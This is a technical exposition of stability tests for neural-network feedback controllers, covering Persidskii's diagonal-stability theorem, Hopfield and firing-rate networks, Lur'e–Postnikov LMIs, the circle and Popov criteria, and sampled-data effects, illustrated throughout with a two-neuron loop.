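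A positive lower edge of the sector also removes the requirement that A be stable. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) uses the sector [a, 1] for the leaky ReLU, so no neuron can switch off completely. Writing f(s) = as + g(s), where g lies in [0, 1 − a], and moving the linear part into the plant changes the matrix that must be stable from A to A + aBC. For $x' = x - 20f(x)$ with a = 0.1, this matrix is 1 − 2 = −1, and the loop is globally stable for every function in the sector. Tanh has a positive lower edge on any bounded range of inputs but not over the whole line, which is how Yin and colleagues can treat unstable plants with a local certificate.

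The engineer can also add a linear term to the controller, so that u is Kx plus the network's output. For a plant $x' = A_p x + B_p u$, this changes the loop's matrix A from $A_p$ to $A_p + B_pK$, which the engineer can make stable by choosing K. The linear term also makes the control signal unbounded, which would remove the limit on tanh networks if real actuators did not saturate. A motor that cuts off its command at a maximum thrust adds another function in the sector [0, 1] between the controller and the plant. With that function at zero, the loop is again the plant alone, and no controller can globally stabilize a plant with an exponentially growing mode through such a motor.

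## The Persidskii test: a Lyapunov function built from the activations

The squared distance fails as a Lyapunov function for the two-neuron loop when the feedback is strong, but V does not have to be quadratic. Persidskii's method builds V from the loop's activations and gives a stability condition on the weight matrix alone.

### Persidskii's theorem

Consider $x' = Af(x)$, where each $f_i$ is continuous, depends only on $x_i$, and satisfies the sign condition and the growth condition. The matrix A is diagonally stable if some diagonal matrix D with positive entries $d_1, \dots, d_n$ makes $DA + A^\top D$ negative definite. By Persidskii's theorem, if A is diagonally stable, the origin is globally asymptotically stable for every such f.

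The proof uses the function

$$V(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n d_i \int_0^{x_i} f_i(s)\,ds.$$

By the sign condition, each integral is positive unless $x_i = 0$, so V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. By the growth condition, V grows without bound in every direction. The partial derivative of V with respect to $x_i$ is $d_i f_i(x_i)$, which gives

$$V' = \sum_i d_i f_i(x_i)\,x_i' = f(x)^\top D A f(x) = \tfrac12 f(x)^\top (DA + A^\top D) f(x).$$

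This is negative whenever f(x) is nonzero, and the sign condition makes f(x) zero only at the origin. So V decreases along every nonzero trajectory, which completes the proof.

The last step treats f(x) as an arbitrary vector, so the condition involves A but not the specific activations. D has to be diagonal because V exists only if Df(x) is the gradient of some function. For a general symmetric P, Pf(x) is a gradient only if $P_{ij}f_j'(x_j) = P_{ij}f_i'(x_i)$ for all x, which forces $P_{ij} = 0$ for $i \neq j$ unless $f_i$ and $f_j$ are linear with the same slope.

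In *Asymptotic Stability of Continuous Time Systems with Saturation Nonlinearities*, Albertini and D'Alessandro apply the theorem to the saturation function, which equals its input s between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that interval. They attribute the statement to Persidskii and complete proofs to papers from 1993 and 1994.

### Which matrices are diagonally stable

For a given A, the condition is an LMI in the weights $d_i$, so a solver can settle it. For two states the answer is available by hand. The matrix

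$$DA + A^\top D = \begin{pmatrix} 2d_1a_{11} & d_1a_{12} + d_2a_{21} \\ d_1a_{12} + d_2a_{21} & 2d_2a_{22} \end{pmatrix}$$

is negative definite exactly when $a_{11}$ and $a_{22}$ are negative and $4d_1d_2a_{11}a_{22} > (d_1a_{12} + d_2a_{21})^2$. If $a_{12}$ and $a_{21}$ have opposite signs, some choice of weights makes the right side zero. If they have the same sign, the best choice reduces the inequality to $a_{11}a_{22} > a_{12}a_{21}$. If one of them is zero, a lopsided choice makes the right side as small as necessary compared with the left. In every case, A is diagonally stable if and only if both diagonal entries are negative and the determinant is positive.

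A stable linear system can fail this test. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ 3 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has trace −1 and determinant 7, so $x' = Ax$ is stable, but $a_{11} = 1$ rules out diagonal stability. The failure is genuine. With $f_1(s) = ks$ and $f_2(s) = s$, the loop is linear with trace k − 2 and determinant 7k, so it is unstable for k above 2. The first state amplifies itself, and only the second holds it back. Raising the gain on the first state strengthens the amplification until the damping of the second no longer suffices.

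Larger diagonally stable matrices must also have only negative diagonal entries, because each one, multiplied by a positive weight, appears on the diagonal of a negative definite matrix. Two families of matrices are diagonally stable whenever they are stable, so they need no search for D. These are symmetric matrices, for which D = I works, and Metzler matrices, which have no negative entries off the diagonal.

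Mei (2022), in *Stability analysis, synchronization, and state observation of generalized Persidskii systems*, credits Persidskii with necessary and sufficient conditions for absolute stability. Diagonal stability as defined above is only sufficient, and two states are enough to show it. Take

$$x_1' = f_2(x_2), \qquad x_2' = -f_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2).$$

Here $a_{11} = 0$, so the matrix is not diagonally stable. But with both weights equal to 1, the derivative of V is $f_1f_2 - f_2f_1 - f_2^2 = -f_2(x_2)^2$. V never increases, and it can stay constant only while $x_2$ remains at zero, which requires $f_1(x_1) = 0$ and hence $x_1 = 0$. LaSalle's principle, a standard extension of Lyapunov's theorem, then gives global asymptotic stability for every admissible pair of functions. For Metzler matrices, diagonal stability is necessary as well as sufficient for absolute stability. The class of functions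 includes f(s) = s, so absolute stability requires $x' = Ax$ to be stable, which for a Metzler matrix implies diagonal stability.

Even more matrices give a stable loop when the activation is fixed. Albertini and D'Alessandro prove that the two-state loop with saturation is globally stable if A is stable as a linear system and one row satisfies $a_{ii} + |a_{ij}| < 0$. That row drives its state into the band between −1 and 1 and keeps it there. Inside the band the flow shrinks areas, which rules out closed orbits, so every trajectory converges to the origin. The proof does not use a Lyapunov function. The matrix with rows (1, −3) and (2, −3) meets their conditions through its second row. It is not diagonally stable, and the loop becomes unstable with $f_1(s) = ks$ for k above 3, so its stability depends on the activation being a saturation.

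### The two-neuron loop

The two-neuron loop has a linear term as well as activations, $x' = -x + W\tanh(x)$, but the same kind of V works. Since the integral of tanh is ln cosh, take $V = \ln\cosh x_1 + \ln\cosh x_2$. Then

$$V' = \tanh(x_1)\bigl(-x_1 + w\tanh(x_2)\bigr) + \tanh(x_2)\bigl(-x_2 - w\tanh(x_1)\bigr) = -x_1\tanh(x_1) - x_2\tanh(x_2).$$

The terms with w cancel, and the rest of the derivative is negative except at the origin. V also grows without bound as the state moves away from the origin, so the loop is globally asymptotically stable for every w. At the point (3, 1) with w = 10, where the squared distance grows, V falls at about 3.7 per unit of time.

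The shape of V explains the difference. Far from the origin, ln cosh(s) is close to |s| − ln 2, so the curves of constant V are nearly diamonds, $|x_1| + |x_2| = c$. The feedback there gives the state a velocity of about (±w, ±w), parallel to the diamond's sides. Strong feedback therefore carries the state around the diamond without pushing it outward, but it does move the state across the circles of constant squared distance.

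The proof still works if tanh is replaced by any two functions that satisfy the sign and growth conditions, each of which contributes $-x_if_i(x_i)$ to $\dot V$. The two weights also don't need to have equal magnitude. If W has rows (0, a) and (−b, 0) with a and b positive, the cross terms cancel for $V = b\ln\cosh x_1 + a\ln\cosh x_2$. The system therefore remains provably stable after a small error in one weight.

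### Networks with a leak

The two-neuron loop belongs to a family that neural-network theorists call Hopfield networks,

$$x' = -Cx + Af(x) + u,$$

where C is diagonal with positive entries, the leak rates, and u is a constant input. In a control loop, −Cx is a plant whose states decay independently, Af(x) is the feedback and u collects the biases. Because u moves the equilibrium, the theorems assume non-decreasing activations and measure all signals from the new resting point.

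Suppose the slopes lie between 0 and ℓ. The leak then contributes to the damping, since $\tilde x_i\tilde f_i \ge \tilde f_i^2/\ell$ for each neuron, with tildes marking deviations from equilibrium. The sum of integrals, with a factor of 2 for convenience, has derivative

$$-2\tilde f^\top DC\tilde x + 2\tilde f^\top DA\tilde f \;\le\; 2\tilde f^\top D\left(A - \tfrac{1}{\ell}C\right)\tilde f.$$

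So it is enough that $A - C/\ell$ be diagonally stable. For slopes in [0, 1], the condition is that $A - C$ be diagonally stable, and with no bound on the slope, it is that $A$ be diagonally stable. A ReLU can return zero while its state is away from rest, so the right side can vanish there too. Adding a small multiple of $|\tilde x|^2$ to $V$ fixes this. The leak contributes a negative term in $\tilde x$ to the derivative, and the cross term is small enough for the strictly negative terms in $\tilde f$ to absorb.

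The matrix $A$ with rows (1, −3) and (3, −2) shows how much the leak helps. With C = I, the first diagonal entry of $A - C/\ell$ is 1 − 1/ℓ, so the network passes the test for every slope bound ℓ below 1. A sigmoid passes easily because its slope is at most 1/4. The limit of 1 is exact, because if the first activation has slope 1 or more around zero and the second outputs zero, the first state no longer returns to zero.

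Kaszkurewicz and Bhaya (1994), in *On a class of globally stable neural circuits*, showed that if the interconnection matrix is diagonally stable, a Hopfield network has exactly one equilibrium, and that equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. Under the same condition, the network remains globally stable after small smooth changes to its equations. Forti and Tesi's 1995 theorem uses the weaker condition on A − C, for activations with slopes in [0, 1]. According to Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, the theorem holds for arbitrary positive leak rates and does not require a symmetric A. Earlier energy-function arguments for Hopfield networks required symmetry, so they do not cover the two-neuron loop.

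The Lyapunov argument starts from an existing equilibrium and shows that there cannot be a second. Forti and Tesi proved existence separately. Diagonal stability keeps the determinant of the linearized loop nonzero for every combination of slopes in [0, 1]. Together with growth at infinity, this makes the right side of the equation a one-to-one map onto the whole space, so it equals zero at exactly one point.

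Liang and Wang (2001), in *An additive diagonal-stability condition for absolute exponential stability of a general class*, weakened the condition on A for the case where the leak rates may take any positive values. They require that subtracting any positive diagonal matrix from A leave a diagonally stable matrix, possibly with different weights each time. The network then converges exponentially for a broad class of monotone activations and all constant inputs. With two neurons their condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and by the two-by-two test it holds when neither diagonal entry is positive and the determinant is not negative. W has a zero diagonal and determinant w², so it meets the condition for every w.

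*Global Convergence of Neural Networks With Discontinuous Neuron Activations* (Forti and Nistri, 2003) extends the diagonal-stability result to bounded, non-decreasing activations with jumps, and gives further conditions under which the network reaches equilibrium in finite time. With jumps, convergence of the states no longer implies convergence of the outputs. For example, replace tanh with the sign function in the two-neuron loop. With $V = |x_1| + |x_2|$ the derivative is −V, so the states decay to zero, but each lap around the origin takes roughly 4V/w. The laps therefore get shorter as V decays, and the outputs keep switching between −1 and 1. An actuator driven by such an output would never settle. Forti and Nistri give a two-neuron example with the same behaviour. *A generalized Persidskii theorem and its applications to nonsmooth gradient dynamical systems* (Bhaya and Kaszkurewicz)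 covers discontinuous systems that solve optimization problems such as linear programs.

### Firing-rate networks

In a firing-rate network the weights sit inside the activation:

$$x' = -Cx + f(Ax + u).$$

If all leak rates equal some c, the change of variables z = Ax + u gives $z' = -cz + Af(z) + cu$, which is a Hopfield network. The Hopfield theorem then applies to z, and x converges when z does.

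With unequal leak rates, the substitution works only if AC = CA. This means $a_{ij}c_j = c_ia_{ij}$ for every pair of neurons, so two neurons with different leak rates cannot be connected. Betteti and colleagues prove global stability under this restriction, assuming that A − C is diagonally stable and the slopes lie in [0, 1]. Their V adds $|\tilde x|^2/2$ to integrals whose upper limits are the entries of $A\tilde x$. The leak contributes the product of $\tilde f$ and $AC\tilde x$ to the derivative of V. This product has a definite sign when AC = CA but can have either sign otherwise. Their paper, first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, leaves the general case as a conjecture supported by Monte Carlo simulations.

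An example in the same paper shows how far the test's limit is from the point where instability begins. It uses the Wilson–Cowan model, in which an excitatory population with self-excitation weight $w_{EE}$ interacts with an inhibitory population with self-inhibition weight $w_{II}$. For unit leak rates, the two-by-two test reduces to $w_{EE} < 1$. The equilibrium inside the operating range becomes unstable, and a sustained oscillation can appear, only when $w_{EE}$ exceeds $w_{II} + 2$, which is 2.5 for $w_{II} = 0.5$. When $w_{EE}$ is between 1 and 2.5, the populations spiral into a single equilibrium for some inputs, but there may be several equilibria for others. A test that certifies stability for every input therefore cannot allow $w_{EE}$ above 1.

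### The matrix inequality for the generalized form

For the larger class with a linear term and several functions of each state, $x' = A_0x + \sum_j A_jf^j(x) + d$, with d a disturbance, Efimov and Aleksandrov combine a quadratic with integrals:

$$V = x^\top Px + 2\sum_{j=1}^M\sum_{i=1}^n \Lambda^j_i\int_0^{x_i}f^j_i(s)\,ds.$$

The unknowns are a positive semidefinite P and non-negative diagonal matrices $\Lambda^j$. With a single set of functions (M = 1), differentiating V and substituting the dynamics gives a quadratic expression in x, f(x) and d, which leads to the condition

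$$\begin{pmatrix} A_0^\top P + PA_0 + \Xi_0 & PA_1 + A_0^\top\Lambda + \Upsilon & P \\ \cdot & A_1^\top\Lambda + \Lambda A_1 + \Xi_1 & \Lambda \\ \cdot & \cdot & -\Gamma \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where ⪯ 0 means negative semidefinite and the dots stand for the transposes of the blocks above the diagonal.

The top left block is the Lyapunov inequality of the linear part, and the middle block is Persidskii's condition on $A_1$. The block between them collects the products of x and f(x), with $PA_1$ coming from the quadratic and $A_0^\top\Lambda$ from the integrals. P and Λ in the last column multiply the disturbance, and Γ sets the price of it. The non-negative diagonal matrices $\Xi_0$, $\Xi_1$ and Υ are the decay left over. If the inequality holds, then

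$$V' \le -x^\top\Xi_0x - f^\top\Xi_1f - 2x^\top\Upsilon f + d^\top\Gamma d.$$

For the decay to be strict, $\Xi_0 + \Xi_1 + 2\Upsilon$ must be positive definite. The term $x^\top P x$ must also grow without bound in every direction in which the integrals do not. With more sets of functions, each pair s < j adds a block $A_s^\top\Lambda^j + \Lambda^sA_j + \Upsilon_{s,j}$. None of the matrices $A_0, \dots, A_M$ has to be stable by itself.

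Without a disturbance, the last row and column drop out and the conclusion is global asymptotic stability. For the two-neuron loop, $A_0 = -I$ and $A_1 = W$. Choosing P = 0, Λ = I, Υ = I and $\Xi_0 = \Xi_1 = 0$ makes every block zero, which satisfies the inequality for every w and reproduces the ln cosh proof. Υ is necessary here. The middle block $W^\top\Lambda + \Lambda W + \Xi_1$ has a non-negative trace, so it must be zero, and then the block beside it must be zero too. Without Υ, that second block is PW − Λ, which is zero only if P and Λ are both zero. All the decay in this loop comes from the product x tanh(x), whose sign enters the inequality through Υ.

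### Disturbances

Global asymptotic stability concerns a loop left to itself. For a drone in steady wind, the relevant property is input-to-state stability, usually abbreviated ISS. A system has this property if

$$\|x(t)\| \le \beta(\|x(0)\|, t) + \gamma\Bigl(\sup_{s \le t}\|d(s)\|\Bigr),$$

where β decays to zero with time and γ increases from γ(0) = 0. The effect of the starting state dies out, and a bounded disturbance leaves a bounded error. The system $x' = -\tanh(x) + d$ is globally asymptotically stable when d = 0, but a constant d = 2 drives x to infinity, because the restoring term never exceeds 1. This system still has the weaker property of integral ISS, in which the integral of some function of the disturbance's size bounds the state. A gust with a finite total effect does no lasting damage.

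Efimov and Aleksandrov's LMI with the Γ block gives integral ISS. Full ISS also requires decay terms that grow without bound as the state does, which bounded activations alone cannot provide. If all the activations in the loop are bounded, making $\Xi_0$ positive definite is enough for full ISS.

The two-neuron loop is input-to-state stable for every w. With $V = \ln\cosh x_1 + \ln\cosh x_2$, the disturbance adds at most $|d_1| + |d_2|$ to V′, while the decay term $x_1\tanh(x_1) + x_2\tanh(x_2)$ grows without limit as the state grows. The LMI with the disturbance still has no solution for this loop if w ≠ 0, because the middle block must be zero as before, which forces the Λ beside it to be zero too. The original theorem states only that LMIs of this kind are sufficient, and this loop is a counterexample to the converse, although some later papers call them necessary and sufficient. Efimov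 and Aleksandrov leave the question of when their LMIs have solutions to future work.

The LMI fails because the sign condition leaves out the slope bound of tanh. Rewriting the linear term brings that bound in:

$$-x = -\tfrac12x - \tfrac12\tanh(x) - \tfrac12\bigl(x - \tanh(x)\bigr).$$

The function x − tanh(x) satisfies the sign condition because the slope of tanh is at most 1. The loop now has two sets of functions, and the matrix multiplying tanh is W − I/2, whose middle block is strictly negative. The choice of Λ = I for tanh, no integral for the other function, and P = pI with p < 1/w² solves the LMI with $\Xi_0$ positive definite, which certifies ISS for every w. The result of the test can therefore depend on how the equation is written.

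### One actuator and many neurons

The forms so far apply each function to a single state. A trained controller applies its activations to weighted sums of states, and Mei and colleagues accordingly integrate each activation up to its weighted sum. For a plant with a single actuator this exposes a serious restriction. Let the loop be

$$x' = A_px + b\sum_k c_kf_k(h_k^\top x),$$

with input weights $h_k$ and output weights $c_k$. The integral terms in V, with weights $\lambda_k$, then contribute the product

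$$2\Bigl(\sum_k\lambda_k(h_k^\top b)f_k\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_kc_kf_k\Bigr)$$

to V′. If the $f_k$ may take any values, a product of two nonzero sums is never positive only when one sum is a negative multiple of the other. So $c_k$ and $h_k^\top b$ must have opposite signs for every neuron: each neuron on its own has to provide negative feedback. Training does not normally enforce this, and a network with dozens of neurons will rarely satisfy it by chance. The sector's upper edge supplies the additional negative terms that remove the restriction, as in the Lur'e tests.

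Efimov and Aleksandrov met the same obstacle, which they described as the low rank of the blocks, when they designed a controller for a linear plant with fewer inputs than states. They removed the products of x and f(x) from the matrix and bounded them separately. Their example is a three-state plant with an unstable eigenvalue at 2 and b = (1, 2, 1). The controller adds to a linear term the functions $|x_i|^{0.5}$ and $|x_i|^{1.5}$, each with the sign of $x_i$. Solving the LMIs gave the same gains for both sets of functions, −(0.0136, 0.0273, 0.0136), which is b times a negative number, up to rounding. The linear gain on the unstable state, −3.91, provides most of the control action near the equilibrium. The closed loop is input-to-state stable for bounded disturbances and globally asymptotically stable for state-dependent disturbances within a bound obtained from the LMIs.

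### Delays, common trajectories and finite horizons

If the controller acts on a delayed measurement, the current state alone no longer determines the future, so V must also depend on a stretch of the past. For generalized Persidskii systems, Mei derives input-to-state stability conditions that depend on the length of the delay. The examples are a model of opinion dynamics and a modified Lotka–Volterra model of competing species. The matrix inequalities in these conditions depend on the state, so they must hold at every state, and a single run of an LMI solver is not enough to check them.

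Another variant concerns whether several systems converge to one common trajectory, which need not be an equilibrium. An integral V does not carry over directly, because the function to integrate for the difference e between two trajectories is f(x + e) − f(x), which changes as x moves. Differentiating the integral therefore produces an extra term of unknown sign. Mei treats the synchronization error as an output and proves that it converges, up to an effect of the disturbances. The thesis applies this result to the Hindmarsh–Rose model of a nerve cell. It also uses the theory to design observers, which reconstruct unmeasured states, for a two-mass spring-damper system and a model of infections in several groups.

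Mei and colleagues also study behaviour over a fixed time interval, motivated by recurrent networks that classify sequences. The output of such a network only has to be in the right range at the final time T and may leave it afterwards. The LMIs for this property need upper and lower bounds on the integrals in V, because the proof has to bound the state on both sides.

### Linear programs instead of matrix inequalities

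A weighted sum of absolute values, $V = \sum_i\eta_i|x_i|$, leads to a simpler test. For the network $x' = -x + Af(x)$ with slopes in [0, 1], neuron j can increase V by at most $\eta_ja_{jj}|f_j|$ through its own state and $\sum_{i\ne j}\eta_i|a_{ij}||f_j|$ through the others, while the leak removes $\eta_j|x_j|$. Since $|f_j| \le |x_j|$, V decreases if

$$\eta_j(a_{jj} - 1) + \sum_{i\ne j}\eta_i|a_{ij}| < 0 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

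These inequalities are linear in the weights $\eta_i$, so a linear program can find them. The same bounds apply to the difference between two trajectories, so the network is also exponentially contracting, even under a time-varying input. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2025) develops this approach for Hopfield, firing-rate, Persidskii and Lur'e systems, using the weighted sum of absolute values (the $\ell_1$ norm) and the weighted largest absolute value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). For the network above, the condition is that A − I remains stable after every off-diagonal entry is replaced by its absolute value.

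Taking absolute values discards the signs, and the stability of the two-neuron loop depends on them. The modified matrix has rows (−1, |w|) and (|w|, −1) and largest eigenvalue |w| − 1, so the linear program certifies the loop only for |w| < 1. Davydov and colleagues prove that every matrix passing the absolute-value test is diagonally stable, but the converse is false. The matrix with rows (−1, −1) and (2, −1) is diagonally stable, yet it fails the test because its modified version has the positive eigenvalue √2 − 1.

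In return, the certificate survives damage to the network. Removing a connection or a neuron from a network that passes leaves a network that also passes, because deleting entries can only reduce the sums. Diagonal stability has no such guarantee for connections. Davydov and colleagues give a three-neuron network with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 15 \\ -1 & -15 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

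for which A − I is diagonally stable with equal weights. Setting the single entry −15 to zero gives the linearized loop an eigenvalue of about +1.2. An engineer who prunes small or redundant weights after certifying a network would have to run the LMI again, but not the linear program. The linear program also scales better to large networks.

Efimov and Aleksandrov obtain a related linear program for generalized Persidskii systems whose matrices are all Metzler. Its constraints require a positive vector λ for which every entry of $A_k^\top\lambda$ is nonpositive for all k and, for each state, the corresponding entry is strictly negative for at least one k. Since V contains only absolute values, the activations need not satisfy the growth condition. The drawback is that the same λ must be used for all the matrices, whereas the LMI allows different weights for each set of functions.

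The worst combination of slopes is harder to find for a Lur'e system with several activations and weights inside them. Davydov and colleagues give a quick sufficient condition that bounds each entry of the linearized loop separately. They also formulate a mixed-integer linear program to find the worst case for given weights η in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Its value is exact when the rows of C are linearly independent, which requires at least as many states as neurons. Trained controllers usually have more neurons than states, so for them the program gives only an upper bound on the expansion rate. Choosing the best η at the same time is an open problem.

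## The Lur'e tests: from a quadratic function to dynamic multipliers

Persidskii's proof uses little about the activations beyond their sign, but the output of tanh or ReLU is also never larger in size than its input. Tests in Lur'e's tradition start from this bound, and the stronger ones add further facts about the activation. Take the loop

$$x' = Ax + Bw, \qquad v = Cx, \qquad w_i = \varphi_i(v_i),$$

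with its equilibrium at the origin and every $\varphi_i$ in the sector [0, 1]. Scaling the columns of B covers any other upper edge. As before, A has to be stable by itself.

### Small gain

Write ‖v‖ for the square root of the integral of |v|² up to some time. Suppose that the linear part, started from rest, turns any input w into an output with ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖w‖. The starting state adds a decaying signal of some finite size c. Since |w| ≤ |v| at every moment,

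$$\|v\| \le c + \gamma\|w\| \le c + \gamma\|v\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|v\| \le \frac{c}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{if } \gamma < 1.$$

The bound does not depend on the time, so v and w have finite total energy, and a stable linear system with such an input settles to zero. This is the small-gain test. The smallest possible γ is the peak, over all frequencies ω, of the largest singular value of

$$G(j\omega) = C(j\omega I - A)^{-1}B,$$

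the matrix that gives the linear part's response to a sinusoidal input. As an LMI, the test asks for a positive definite P and a positive diagonal T with

$$\begin{pmatrix} A^\top P + PA + C^\top TC & PB \\ B^\top P & -T \end{pmatrix} \prec 0,$$

which is the S-procedure applied to the inequalities $v_i^2 - w_i^2 \ge 0$. The entries of T are the multipliers, and they can make the LMI succeed where the plain gain is above 1.

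For the two-neuron loop, A = −I, B = W and C = I. The matrix W rotates a vector by 90 degrees and scales its length by |w|, so the gain at frequency ω is $|w|/\sqrt{1+\omega^2}$, which peaks at |w| when ω = 0. The test therefore proves stability for |w| < 1, and scaling the two neurons differently only raises the peak. This limit is exact for this class of functions, because the class still includes the neuron with output −s that makes the loop unstable for w > 1. To prove stability for larger |w|, the test has to exclude negative gains.

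### A quadratic V with sector multipliers

The sector inequality $w_i(v_i - w_i) \ge 0$ does exclude them. For the sector [0, 1], the LMI already derived from $V = x^\top Px$ reads as follows, with the multipliers renamed T to free the letter Λ for the integral terms:

$$\begin{pmatrix} A^\top P + PA & PB + C^\top T \\ B^\top P + TC & -2T \end{pmatrix} \prec 0.$$

This is the circle criterion in LMI form. For the two-neuron loop, try P = I and T = tI. The block in the corner is W + tI, and because W is skew-symmetric, $(W + tI)(W+tI)^\top = (w^2 + t^2)I$. The matrix is therefore negative definite exactly when

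$$4t > w^2 + t^2.$$

The best choice is t = 2, which proves stability for |w| < 2. Other choices of P and T cannot extend this range. A quarter turn of the state space maps the loop to itself and swaps the neurons, so averaging any solution over the four quarter turns gives a solution with P = pI and T = tI.

The bound of 2 is too small for tanh, but a quadratic V must fail at some w. The inequality holds at each moment separately, so the LMI also covers activations that change over time. For w = 4, we can replace each neuron by a gain that switches between 0 and 1, which keeps it inside the sector. If the state starts at (0, 1) with only the neuron that reads $x_2$ switched on, it reaches $e^{-3/4}(3, 1)$ after 3/4 of a time unit. If that neuron is then switched off and the other one on, the state reaches $e^{-5/6}(3, 0) \approx (1.30, 0)$ after another 1/12. It has made a quarter turn and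 is 30% further from the origin. Repeating the pattern with the roles swapped adds another 30% each quarter turn, so the state grows without bound. Any proof of stability for w = 4 must therefore use the fact that tanh does not change over time.

### Adding integrals: the Lur'e–Postnikov function

An integral of the activation brings in that fact, because the integral is a function of the state only if the activation does not change with time. Take

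$$V = x^\top Px + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\int_0^{C_ix}\varphi_i(s)\,ds, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $C_i$ is the i-th row of C. The sector makes each integral non-negative, and the quadratic makes V grow in every direction. Differentiating the integrals gives $2w^\top\Lambda C(Ax + Bw)$, with Λ the diagonal matrix of the $\lambda_i$. Adding the sector terms $2w^\top T(Cx - w)$ leads to

$$\begin{pmatrix} A^\top P + PA & PB + A^\top C^\top\Lambda + C^\top T \\ \cdot & \Lambda CB + B^\top C^\top\Lambda - 2T \end{pmatrix} \prec 0.$$

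Setting Λ = 0 recovers the circle criterion. The −2T in the lower right block supplies the negative terms that remove the single-actuator restriction of Persidskii's method.

For the two-neuron loop with P = I, Λ = λI and T = tI, the terms ΛW and its transpose cancel, the corner block is W + (t − λ)I, and the condition becomes

$$4t > w^2 + (t - \lambda)^2.$$

Without λ, increasing t to beat w² eventually backfires because of the t² on the right. With λ = t that term disappears, and t = w² satisfies the condition for every w ≠ 0. The matching function is

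$$V = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2w^2(\ln\cosh x_1 + \ln\cosh x_2).$$

At the point (3, 1) with w = 10, where the squared distance grows, this V falls at about 744 per unit of time. A solver can find P, Λ and T even for loops without the convenient cancellations that Persidskii's proof relies on.

### From matrices to frequency plots

The classical versions of these tests are conditions on a plot of G(jω), and the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma connects them to the LMIs. Half of the lemma takes one line. Feed the linear part a complex sinusoid, so that x is the vector $(j\omega I - A)^{-1}Bw$ and $Ax + Bw = j\omega x$. The terms with P contribute

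$$2\,\mathrm{Re}\;x^*P(Ax+Bw) = 2\,\mathrm{Re}\;(j\omega\,x^*Px) = 0,$$

because $x^*Px$ is real. P drops out, and what remains of the LMI is an inequality for each frequency. For a single neuron, with q = λ/t, it says

$$\mathrm{Re}\,\bigl[(1 + j\omega q)\,G(j\omega)\bigr] < 1 \quad\text{for all } \omega, \text{ including the limit } \omega\to\infty.$$

This is the Popov criterion, and q = 0 gives the circle criterion for the sector [0, 1]. *Stability Analysis of Fractional Order Systems Described in the Lur'e Structure* (2015) gives the Popov inequality for negative feedback, which flips the sign of G, and for a sector with upper edge k, which replaces the 1 by 1/k. The other half of the lemma, which is much harder to prove, is that if A is stable and the inequality holds at every frequency, then some matrix P solves the LMI. Yakubovich proved this in 1962 for strict inequalities, and Kalman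 proved it in 1963 for non-strict ones.

Popov originally worked with frequency responses, without any Lyapunov function, according to *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021). He connected the two in 1961 by proving that if a Lyapunov function of the Lur'e–Postnikov form exists, the frequency condition holds. Yakubovich's lemma supplied the converse.

The circle criterion for the sector [0, 1] requires the plot of G(jω) to lie to the left of the vertical line through 1. If the lower edge of the sector is positive, the line becomes a circle, hence the criterion's name. The Popov criterion uses a plot of ω Im G against Re G and allows the line to tilt, with slope 1/q.

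The two-neuron loop shows all three tests in one picture. W has orthogonal eigenvectors with eigenvalues ±iw, so the matrix inequalities split into scalar ones for the curves

$$g(\omega) = \frac{\pm iw}{1 + i\omega}.$$

Each curve is a circle of diameter |w| that passes through 0 and either iw or −iw. The small-gain test requires the circle's farthest point from the origin, at distance |w|, to be within distance 1. The circle criterion requires only that its rightmost point, with real part |w|/2, lie left of 1, so it allows |w| to be twice as large. With q = 1, the Popov factor 1 + iω cancels the denominator and leaves ±iw at every frequency. The real part is then zero, so the size of w no longer matters.

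With dozens of neurons, the plot is replaced by a matrix condition that must hold at infinitely many frequencies, with unknown multipliers T and Λ. The LMI covers all frequencies at once and also finds the multipliers. The frequency form is still useful for diagnosis because it shows the frequency at which a test fails. For the two-neuron loop, the circle criterion fails at ω = 1.

### Why the integrals stop at the first layer

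A controller with several hidden layers has feedthrough, v = Cx + Dw. The sector inequalities still fit, adding $TD + D^\top T$ to the lower right block. The integrals do not. Differentiating one of them gives $w_iv_i'$, so the LMI needs $v_i'$ as a linear function of x and w. In the matrix N with which Yin and colleagues describe a controller, the state enters only the rows of the first layer, and there $v_i' = C_i(Ax + Bw)$. In the second layer, $v_i$ is a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, so

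$$v_i' = \sum_k D_{ik}\,\varphi_k'(v_k)\,v_k'.$$

The slopes $\varphi_k'(v_k)$ change with the state, so the expression is no longer linear. The usual remedy is to set $\lambda_i = 0$ for every neuron beyond the first layer. The analyst can instead treat $z_k = w_k'$ as an additional signal, which satisfies $z_k(v_k' - z_k) \ge 0$ when the slopes lie in [0, 1]. This restores the second-layer integrals but adds a row and a column to the LMI for every first-layer neuron.

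Some networks, such as gated recurrent networks, do not fit the form. In these networks, one neuron's output multiplies another signal. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) points out that such products break the structure the standard LMI depends on, a linear map followed by a fixed scalar function.

### What changes in discrete time

A digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds its output in between. If the two-neuron controller updates every δ time units, the loop becomes

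$$x^+ = ax + (1 - a)W\tanh(x), \qquad a = e^{-\delta}.$$

Its linear approximation has eigenvalues a ± i(1 − a)w, and they lie inside the unit circle only if

$$w^2 < \frac{1+a}{1-a}.$$

For δ = 0.1 the limit is |w| ≈ 4.47. In continuous time the loop is stable for every w, but in the sampled loop strong feedback keeps acting on an outdated state between samples. A stability certificate for the continuous-time loop therefore does not guarantee that its digital implementation is stable.

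With $V = x^\top Px$ the discrete-time LMI is

$$\begin{pmatrix} A^\top PA - P & A^\top PB + C^\top T \\ \cdot & B^\top PB - 2T \end{pmatrix} \prec 0.$$

The same calculation for the sampled loop, with A = aI and B = (1 − a)W, gives |w| < 1 + a, which is about 1.90 for δ = 0.1. As δ shrinks, the bound approaches the continuous-time value of 2. The small-gain condition again gives |w| < 1.

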